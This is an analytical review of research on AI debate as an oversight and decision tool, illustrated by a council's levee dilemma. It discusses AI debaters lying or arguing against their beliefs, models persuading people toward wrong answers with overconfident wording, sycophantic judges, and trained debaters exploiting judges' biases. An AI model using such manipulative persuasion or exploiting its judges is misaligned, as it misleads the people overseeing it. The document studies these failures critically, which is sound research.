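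For the levee debate, the council could hear Alice and Bob in both orders and distrust any verdict that changed. Sensitivity to order is one of the few errors that researchers can detect on a moral question without knowing the right answer. The tests in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), which studies models as legal decision tools, include whether a model's judgment stays the same when the arguments are reordered. The paper calls for a judge who can be persuaded by a good argument but doesn't always agree with the latest one or with the best advocate.

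### Whether believing a case helps to win it

Simultaneous debates avoid the problem of who picks a side, because every model argues both. The strongest debater there was o3, which won 69% of its debates against GPT-4o, 61% against Claude and 80% against Gemini. Carro and colleagues summarised such results with Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players. If two debaters have ratings E₁ and E₂, the probability that the first one wins is

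1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400)).

The ratings were 111 for o3, 13 for Claude, −35 for GPT-4o and −88 for Gemini. The gap between o3 and Gemini implies that o3 should beat Gemini 76% of the time, and it actually won slightly more often.

They then gave each model two ratings, one for debates in which it argued for its belief and one for debates in which it argued against that belief. All four models were more persuasive when they argued for what they believed. The same was true in sequential debates, where the gap was fairly small for o3 and Gemini and larger for the other two.

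Carro and colleagues conclude that this supports the central claim of debate, that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. But models also did better when arguing for their own beliefs in consultancy, where they had no opponent. That makes the conclusion doubtful, because the advantage can't have come only from opponents exposing models that argued against their beliefs.

The judge's own views may explain much of it. Claude 3.5 Haiku heard each question argued many times, by different models, and mostly reached the same verdict:

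| Setting | Share of verdicts for the judge's more frequent choice | Share to expect if the judge tossed coins |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Consultancy | 77.7% | 64% |
| Sequential debate | 85.9% | 61% |
| Simultaneous debate | 84.5% | 58% |

Carro and colleagues infer that the judge's prior beliefs played a substantial role. If the debaters shared those beliefs on most questions, as seems likely for questions like whether to take a bribe, a model arguing for its own belief was usually also arguing for the judge's. It would win more often even if believing its position did not improve its arguments. A cleaner test would assign the same side of the same question to two models, only one of which believes that side is right.

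The table also suggests that a single consultant moved the judge more than two debaters did. Debate kept this judge closer to its usual view, which is an advantage only if that view was good.

### From conviction to honesty

If models do argue better for what they believe, then Alice will argue better for the buyout if she believes that attachment to a neighbourhood counts for nothing, even if she is wrong. A surveyor can correct a mistaken belief about the height of the levee, but no measurement can settle a question of value in the same way. The advantage therefore goes to whatever the debaters happen to believe, and two copies of one model will usually believe the same thing.

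Sincere debaters would not be enough to protect the judge either. Holland and colleagues point out that a debater can steer how a judge interprets evidence without saying anything false. In a moral debate, the two sides argue mostly about interpretation.

Training could also remove the advantage, because debaters that train on thousands of verdicts would get a lot of practice at defending whichever side wins. Carro and colleagues mention evidence that lying takes people less effort with practice, and they leave open whether their result will hold for highly capable AI systems.

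Their last finding seems to contradict the one about persuasion. They gave GPT-5-chat pairs of arguments by the same model on the same question, one for that model's belief and one against it, without saying which was which. GPT-5-chat rated the arguments against the model's belief more relevant, clearer and better supported by evidence. In the sequential debates, the p-value for each criterion was below 0.0001, which with 1,740 pairs requires a preference of at least about 55% to 45%. The arguments against the model's belief also attacked the opponent slightly more.

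Carro and colleagues suggest that lying takes more effort and so produces more elaborate arguments, though they are unsure whether this applies to AI systems. Another possible explanation is that the unpopular side needs more argument. A model can reject a bribe in one sentence but needs a longer argument to defend taking it, and a judge can find that defence clear and still reject the bribe. Because the two findings come from different judges answering different questions, both can be true. They matter for the choice of reward, because rewarding debaters for the quality of their arguments could favour the side they don't believe, while rewarding them for wins favours the side the judge already likes.

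### Scoring argument quality and wins

In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) at Google DeepMind rewarded a model for the quality of its arguments, without using debate. They took moral dilemmas from classic novels and used a logic solver to check that each was a real conflict. The reward came from a judge that rated arguments much as human annotators did. Training made the model more decisive and its answers less dependent on the order of the options, but it remained sycophantic and sensitive to how someone framed the dilemma. Checking that a judge gives the same verdict in both orders is therefore useful, but a judge that passes may still tell people what they want to hear.

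Researchers more often evaluate debates about policy by counting wins. *A superpersuasive autonomous policy debating system* (Roush, Gonier and colleagues, 2025) describes DeepDebater, a system for American competitive policy debate, in which one team proposes a plan and the other argues against it. DeepDebater draws on more than three million pieces of evidence from school and college tournaments. In 20 simulated debates against human-written cases, with Gemini as judge, it won nine of ten when it attacked a human plan and eight of ten when it defended its own.

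With so few debates, the true win rate could plausibly lie anywhere between about 62% and 97%. The win rate also does not show whether DeepDebater's plans were much better than the human ones or the judge rewarded debating skill regardless of the plan. Having each system defend the same plan in turn would help distinguish these explanations.

Roush and colleagues also had Claude and GPT-4.1 judge the same transcripts. They favoured DeepDebater 80% and 83% of the time, close to Gemini's 85%. This agreement makes it less likely that the result depends on one model's quirks, but all three may favour dense evidence, which Gemini often praised. The researchers also asked five experienced debate coaches to rate a few individual arguments from 1 to 5. DeepDebater averaged 4.32 for quality against 3.65 for human arguments, and 4.45 for factual accuracy against 3.98. The accuracy ratings come closest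 to a check against the truth, but they concern the evidence for a plan, not the results of carrying it out.

*Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (2026) also studies persuasiveness in policy debates, using 192 debates about the trade-offs of government intervention in the United Kingdom. Of these, 144 were between models. The researchers assigned each debater a left-wing or right-wing position, so the results can show how well models argue but not which policies they would recommend.

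### Agreement with people and between models

AI judges can also be tested on whether they pick the same winners as people do. *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (2026) reconstructs debates from Debate.org, shows models both sides, and compares their preferences with the original human votes. People spread wins more evenly across political orientations than the models did. The models were most resistant to debaters on the radical right, and a debater's politics predicted the models' responses better than the debater's knowledge or rhetoric did.

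Irving and colleagues wanted to train a model to predict human verdicts and let it judge most debates. For that purpose, its verdicts need to match people's, even though votes on a website don't show which side deserved to win. An AI judge with a stronger political preference than the people it stands in for would train debaters to appeal to its preferences rather than theirs.

Sachdeva and van Nuenen removed the judge and measured whether the debaters came to agree. They took 1,000 disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, choosing those on which commenters disagreed most. Two models at a time assigned blame, read each other's reasons and could revise their verdicts, for up to four rounds. These are the results when both models answered at the same time:

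| Pair | Agreed immediately | Agreed after debate | Never agreed | Disputes in which each model changed its verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 | 66.1% | 24.5% | 9.4% | Claude 28.2%, GPT-4.1 3.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash | About half | 38.5% | 11.5% | Claude 34.1%, Gemini 33.3% |
| GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash | 53.6% | 29.0% | 17.4% | GPT-4.1 0.6%, Gemini 41.2% |

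Two models can reach agreement because one rarely changes its verdict, whether or not it has the better argument. When GPT-4.1 debated Gemini, it changed its verdict in only six of 1,000 disputes, so nearly all of the 290 agreements they later reached came from Gemini changing its verdict. GPT-4.1 had initially cleared the person who posted in about 85% of cases, compared with about 51% for Gemini. A town that took their consensus as advice would mostly get GPT-4.1's initial opinion.

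Sachdeva and van Nuenen also had another model list up to five values behind each verdict, such as personal autonomy or honest communication. When two models moved from disagreement to agreement, the overlap between their lists grew by 30% to 60%, compared with 6% to 17% when they never agreed. The models that reached a consensus also came to give more similar reasons, so they weren't only matching each other's verdicts, though this doesn't show that the reasons were good.

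Researchers can instead give the judge an explicit standard. In *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (2026), an AI adjudicator scores each challenge and reply from 0 to 1, separately for logic and ethics, using a system of logic and a system of ethics that the experimenters choose. The experimenters also choose two weights, adding up to 1, for the logic and ethics scores. Suppose Bob's challenge to the levee scores 0.8 for logic and 0.4 for ethics, and Alice's reply scores 0.6 and 0.7. With equal weights, Alice leads by 0.65 to 0.60. If logic counts for 70%, Bob leads by 0.68 to 0.63. Anyone who disagrees with the verdict can see the weights and dispute them, but the adjudicator still has to decide what makes a reply about a neighbourhood worth 0.7 for ethics.

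## Experiments with people as judges and as debaters

Experimenters can tell an AI judge how to weigh logic against ethics, but a human judge already has opinions. Michael and colleagues largely avoided this problem by asking about obscure science-fiction stories. In 91% of their debates, the judge began by giving each answer a probability between 45% and 55%. A council member who has lived beside the river for forty years would not start out so undecided. Two later studies also used questions with known answers, but many judges already leaned one way on them.

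### Judges who already have a view

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, surveyed 650 people about COVID-19 and recruited 68 of them as judges. Half accepted the scientific consensus and half were sceptical of it. The judges assessed claims such as that homemade cloth masks block viruses less well than surgical masks, which the researchers could check against scientific papers. Each judge said whether a claim was true and how confident they were, read three rounds of argument by GPT-4o, and answered again. They could put questions to the debaters or, in consultancy, to the single consultant, who argued for the wrong answer half the time. There were 448 sessions of each kind. (The researchers also used claims about climate change, but only language models judged those.)

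| Judges | Correct before and after debate | Correct before and after consultancy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All | 63.2%, then 70.1% | 61.4%, then 60.0% |
| Accept the consensus | 64.2%, then 71.1% | 63.4%, then 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0%, then 69.0% | 59.3%, then 64.3% |

Rahman and colleagues emphasise the difference in final accuracy between debate and consultancy, which is 10 percentage points overall and 15 for judges who accept the consensus. For sceptical judges it is 4.7 points, which could be due to chance (p = 0.2). These judges also started with lower accuracy in consultancy, so their gains were closer, at seven points from debate and five from consultancy. A test of whether debate's advantage differs between the two groups was inconclusive.

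Before hearing any arguments, the sceptics were almost as accurate as everyone else. People's general views of the pandemic poorly predicted which specific claims they would get wrong, so the study is a weaker test of whether debate can overcome mistaken beliefs than it first appears.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* made the link between general and specific beliefs much closer. It used 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten developments in science and technology that most people know little about. For example, someone who believed that nobody had ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft might have to say whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or only paid for research and gave up. The false belief makes the second answer tempting.

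The 507 participants each saw only one session. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters and the consultant. Among the 92 people who judged a debate and then answered the same question again, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = .028). Those who began with the false general belief improved from 20% to 44%, and those with the true one from 62% to 70%. Among the 80 people who questioned a consultant, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%.

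The improvement is large, but the final accuracy is modest. With 92 judges, the true accuracy after debate could plausibly be anywhere from 47% to 68%, so it may be no better than a coin toss. The debate group also started well below the consultancy group, which left it more room to improve. Most people who began with the false general belief still gave the wrong answer after the debate.

### Fewer people misled

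Both studies also recorded how many judges changed their minds in each direction. Each percentage below is a share of all sessions of that kind. The first two rows cover only Rahman and colleagues' judges who accepted the consensus.

| Judges and format | Went from wrong to right | Went from right to wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| COVID-19 claims, debate | 15.5% | 8.6% |
| COVID-19 claims, consultancy | 15.5% | 22.9% |
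| Science and technology, debate | 20.7% | 4.3% |
| Science and technology, consultancy | 20.0% | 22.5% |

Almost exactly the same share of judges switched from a wrong answer to a right one under debate and consultancy. Debate did better because far fewer judges switched from a right answer to a wrong one. The sceptical judges in the COVID-19 study are an exception, since Rahman and colleagues found no clear difference in how these judges changed their answers under the two formats.

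For a council, this would make a second debater mainly a protection against a persuasive bad adviser. How much that protection is worth depends on how often a single adviser would be wrong. In the COVID-19 study, judges ended up right in 84% of sessions when the consultant argued for the truth, and 37% when the consultant argued against it. If those rates held for an adviser who is right a fraction q of the time, the judge would be right with probability

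0.84q + 0.37(1 − q).

Judges who hear from an adviser would match debate's 70.1% accuracy if the adviser were right about 70% of the time. If the adviser were right 80% of the time, judges would be right about 75% of the time, which is better than with debate. The council could use this comparison for questions on which the adviser has a record, but the adviser has no record on choices between levees and buyouts, because nobody can score those choices.

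Debate worked less well with people who were sure of a wrong answer. Among COVID-19 judges who started out wrong and at least 70 out of 100 confident, 33% switched after a debate and 42% after a consultancy. That difference could be due to chance, but it gives no reason to think a second debater helps persuade these judges.

Consultancy also made people more confident without making them more accurate. In the science and technology study, average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100 after consultancy and from 58 to 68 after debate. Rahman and colleagues scored their judges' confidence with the Brier score, on which lower is better, and got 0.231 for debate and 0.335 for consultancy. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25, so if confidence is read as a probability, judges did worse than that after consultancy and only slightly better after debate.

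Judges' confidence after a debate still partly predicted whether they were right. The science and technology researchers pooled everyone who had judged a debate on a question and then answered it, except those who later joined a discussion with AI models. These judges were right 61% of the time overall, and the 28% whose confidence was at least 85 were right 75% of the time. A council could act on confident verdicts and, if delay is not dangerous, investigate further when its members are unsure.

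### Related questions, groups and model judges

A verdict about one fact is more useful if the judge also draws the right conclusions from it. For example, a council member who learns that the levee has sunk should also expect more floods. The science and technology researchers had 89 people judge a debate on one question and answer a different question about the same technology. Accuracy on the second question was 50.6% before the debate and 58.4% after it. The researchers take this as a sign that correcting one belief helps correct related ones, because people who answered the debated question reached a similar 57.6%. The evidence is weak, however, because 58.4% was not significantly better than chance.

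Some judges, such as a council, decide as a group. When the researchers sorted judges of the same debate into groups of three and counted their votes, the majority was right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. Giving more weight to confident judges raised the accuracy after the debate to 65.3%. The judges in these groups had not discussed their votes, because the researchers formed the groups afterwards from existing answers. In a separate condition, small groups of people read a debate and then discussed it online for three to ten minutes. Their individual accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% after reading and was 62.2% after the discussion, so the discussion did not improve accuracy further. Longer discussions might still help, especially on questions of value, where they may help people work out what they want.

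Language models were less consistent judges. Without any planted belief, accuracy rose from 85% to 90% for GPT-5.2 and fell from 72% to 48% for the small open model Gemma-3-4B. Claude Sonnet 4 went from 85% to 79%, which may be chance. The larger models probably knew many of the answers from their training data, which left debate little to add. These results suggest the title's claim that weaker models do not correct their judgements is too broad, but they vary enough that a developer would need to test a particular model before using it as a judge.

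Rahman and colleagues got better results by giving GPT-4o the age, politics, COVID-19 beliefs and other characteristics of their human judges. These imitation judges were right 78.5% of the time after debates, compared with 70.1% for the people. They were therefore better judges of COVID-19 claims, but not necessarily good stand-ins for people, as Irving and colleagues wanted a model judge to be. The imitation judges agreed with the people they imitated in 66% of debates, compared with the roughly 61% expected from two judges with those accuracies whose mistakes were unrelated.

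### From claims to choices

These results should carry over best to the factual parts of a decision. If Alice says that the levee has sunk and Bob denies it, the council member has much the same task as someone judging a claim about masks. The results should carry over less well to the choice between plans, because none of these judges had to forecast an action's effects or weigh one good against another.

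The researchers also assigned the debaters their sides, so one debater always defended the truth. When debaters choose their own plans, both may recommend the levee because the council likes it, and the council member who is wrong about the levee may then hear no argument against it. The models in both studies had no training on verdicts either, so they had not learned to exploit judges' weaknesses. Trained debaters might, which is a worry because *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* found that manipulative presentation moved human judges towards the side that used it, whether or not that side was right.

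More skilled debaters could also help. Michael and colleagues examined the wrong verdicts in debates between people and attributed 46% of them to the honest debater missing an important argument or piece of evidence, a mistake better debaters should make less often. In consultancy, they attributed 52% of the errors to consultants obscuring the evidence, and more skilled consultants would presumably obscure it better.

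Judges caused some of the errors by stopping too soon. Michael and colleagues let them choose when to end a debate and scored them by

log₂(probability given to the correct answer) − 0.05 × number of extra rounds.

Each additional round lowered a judge's score by about as much as being 80% sure of the right answer instead of 83%. In a third of the wrong verdicts, the judge had stopped after a single round or immediately after changing their mind, before the debaters could respond. A council faces a similar tradeoff when each further hearing delays the work, and it may benefit from allowing at least one more reply after its members change sides.

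### Persuasion about events to come

People can also be talked into or out of a forecast. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) ran an online quiz with 888 people. Each quiz had ten two-choice questions. At least three were forecasts, such as whether it would rain in Phoenix on a certain day or whether the S&P 500 would close higher than on the day of the quiz, and the rest were trivia and trick questions. Some people worked alone, and the others chatted with a persuader, either a person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, who tried to steer them to the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others. Human persuaders earned money when the quiz taker chose the answer they argued for, and quiz takers earned money for being right.

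The answers to the forecasting questions weren't known yet, so the researchers gave Claude recent data on the quantity in question and told it to treat whichever outcome it thought more likely as correct. "Truthful" persuasion on these questions therefore meant arguing for its own best guess, much as a sincere adviser would.

| Persuader | Quiz taker's accuracy when steered to the right answer | When steered to the wrong answer |
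| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |
| Paid person | 78.0% | 62.4% |

People working alone were right 70.2% of the time. Claude was more persuasive than the human persuaders whether it argued for the right or the wrong answer, and the difference was greater for the wrong answer. These figures combine all three kinds of question, so they don't show the effect on forecasts alone. If the persuaders had been equally likely to argue for either answer, people's average accuracy would have been 68.8% with Claude and 70.2% with the human persuaders, no better than working alone. Consultancy, which uses a single adviser of unknown honesty, did not help either.

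Claude wrote about 70 words per chat, compared with 14 for the human persuaders, and used more words that express complete certainty, such as "definitely". Liu and colleagues found that these words partly accounted for Claude's advantage, but they warn that the analysis was exploratory and that the words may just occur alongside something else that persuades people. This is worrying for forecasts, because an honest forecaster who thinks rain is 60% likely should not say it will definitely rain. In a debate, Bob could point out that Alice's evidence doesn't justify her certainty. Liu and colleagues could not test whether that works, because their experiment had no second persuader.

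People learned to resist Claude's persuasion. When quiz takers stayed at least 80% confident in the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one, they followed its later advice 60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%. There was no such drop for human persuaders. But people can notice bad advice this way only when they already know the answer, as they might with a trivia question. A council member who gets bad advice on a thirty-year flood forecast may never notice.

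The quiz's 18 forecasts were also easier to test than forecasts about a plan, because none depended on what the quiz taker decided and researchers could score them all once the day arrived.

### Eight weeks of argument about AI risk

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes an eight-week argument, held in April and May 2023, among 22 people who disagreed about the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The 11 sceptics were mostly superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate forecasts, and the 11 concerned participants were experts in the field. Both groups read, wrote to each other, held video calls and revised their forecasts. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

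| Group | Median forecast before | Median forecast after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sceptical | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |

Almost all the movement came from the concerned group, and many participants said their changes were not due to arguments made during the project. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the remaining gap.

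Nobody yet knows whether the concerned group moved towards the truth. Reaching 2100 without a catastrophe would not settle it. In their final forecasts, the concerned group gave that outcome a probability of 80% and the sceptics gave it 99.88%, so it would be only about 1.25 times as likely if the sceptics were right. Most of the shorter-term questions that the participants considered resolve in 2030, and those will show which group was better at forecasting the near future.

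The participants spent much of their time looking for cruxes, questions answerable by 2030 whose answers would change their forecasts for 2100. One of the strongest was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The researchers calculated that the answer to one of the best questions would, on average, narrow the 22.7-percentage-point gap between a typical sceptic's forecast and a typical concerned participant's by only 1.2 points. Progress on many AI abilities and near-term economic effects were weak cruxes, although people often discuss them.

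The two groups disagreed more about when things would happen than about what would eventually happen. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics gave a median chance of 30% that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being, and the concerned group gave 40%. The sceptics expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2450, and the concerned group in 2045. A debate about whether AI is dangerous could therefore have missed much of the disagreement. The same could happen with the levee if Alice and Bob agree that it will eventually fail but never discuss whether that will take twenty years or two hundred.

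The groups also disagreed about what counts as good evidence. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted arguments with many steps. The concerned group gave such arguments more weight and pointed to species that died out after more intelligent ones arrived. In the discussion under the institute's post, one reader suggested that anyone who predicts a break with the past needs a longer argument, because the other side only has to cite the historical record. Another replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that failing to persuade people who have good forecasting records is a strong sign that the argument isn't good enough. A human judge in an AI debate would also have a view about what counts as good evidence, and that view could decide the verdict before the debaters reach the details.

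The Forecasting Research Institute had earlier run a larger tournament that rewarded both accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments about threats such as nuclear war, pandemics and AI. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored the 169 participants on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate overall, so a judge who could not follow the arguments would have gained little by siding with either group because of its credentials. The comparison does not show whether arguing made anyone more accurate. Testing that would require a similar group that made forecasts without arguing.

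Searching for cruxes would work well in AI debate. Before the council votes, a judge could ask Alice and Bob which early observation would most change their forecasts, and the town could then measure it. But the collaboration suggests that such a measurement may not resolve most of a long-term disagreement, so it may be a poor substitute for the final outcome when rewarding debaters.

The lack of persuasion may matter less for AI debate. These participants were trying to change the minds of people who had already taken a side, while AI debaters address a judge, who may be undecided and can learn from the debate even if the debaters never agree. The participants also had no reason to win at the other side's expense, so the project doesn't show how people would argue about forecasts under debate's zero-sum reward.

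### People who debate a plan

Management researchers have studied something closer to the council's problem. Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan (1986), in *Group Approaches for Improving Strategic Decision Making*, had groups of business students study a company's situation and recommend a strategy. The groups used one of three methods, described here with the levee:

- **Dialectical inquiry:** Half the group proposes raising the levee and lists its assumptions, for example that the soil can carry a higher bank. The other half assumes the opposite and builds a rival plan on that basis, such as the buyout. They debate, agree on which assumptions to keep, and write a recommendation together.
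- **Devil's advocacy:** Half the group proposes raising the levee and lists its assumptions. The other half attacks the plan without offering another one. The first half revises the plan until both halves can accept it.
- **Consensus:** The whole group discusses the problem freely and looks for a plan that everyone accepts.

No company carried out the strategies, so the researchers relied on ratings of the recommendations and the assumptions behind them. Groups that used dialectical inquiry or devil's advocacy produced better recommendations and assumptions than the consensus groups. Dialectical inquiry also produced better assumptions than devil's advocacy. But members of the consensus groups were more satisfied, accepted their group's decision more readily and were more willing to work together again.

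Ratings are a reasonable way to score a plan that nobody will try, but they measure how good the plan looks to an informed reader. A group that spends an hour attacking assumptions may write a more careful document without choosing a more profitable strategy. AI debaters rewarded according to a panel's ratings would have the same problem.

Schwenk (1990) combined the results of earlier experiments in *Effects of Devil's Advocacy and Dialectical Inquiry on Decision Making*. Many of these compared structured conflict with an "expert" condition, in which people received a single recommendation and no challenge to it, much as in consultancy. Devil's advocacy clearly outperformed the unchallenged expert, while the evidence for dialectical inquiry was less consistent. One possible reason is that dialectical inquiry builds a rival plan by reversing the first plan's assumptions, which may produce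 a bad plan. If the first plan correctly assumes that the soil can carry a higher bank, a rival that assumes otherwise will mostly waste the group's time, whereas a critic can concentrate on the first plan's actual flaws.

In the holiday example and the sepsis experiment, each debater defends a different option, as in dialectical inquiry. A developer could instead have one system propose an action and reward the other for finding flaws in it. The management results suggest that this simpler arrangement may be enough to improve on unchallenged advice. However, a critic who never has to offer a better option can object to every plan, even when the council must choose one to deal with the river.

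In both methods, people attack a plan because someone told them to. *Devil's Advocate Versus Authentic Dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared a person who sincerely held a minority view with people assigned to argue for it. The sincere dissenter led the others to come up with more and better solutions. Charlan Nemeth's explanation is partly that sincere dissent takes courage and makes listeners reconsider their position, while they can dismiss an assigned critic as playing a part.

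It is unclear what would correspond to sincerity in an AI debater. A judge who knows that training rewards Bob for winning may treat all his objections, even the good ones, as mere attempts to win. Bob may also not believe his own objections, since language models in moral debates often took the side they expected the judge to favour. But an AI debater doesn't need courage to disagree with a council, and a judge can check an objection about the soil without knowing whether Bob means it. Sincerity probably matters more when the objection concerns values and the judge has nothing to check.

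The management experiments differ most from AI debate at the end, when the people who had argued wrote the final plan together and could combine the best parts of each side's case. For example, they might raise a shorter stretch of the levee and buy out only the lowest houses. They weren't rewarded for defeating each other, so they lost nothing by adopting the other side's idea. The rules of AI debate, however, penalise Alice for switching to a better plan halfway through. To get the same benefit from AI debaters, the council could hold a second debate in which either side may propose a combined plan, using what came out of the first.
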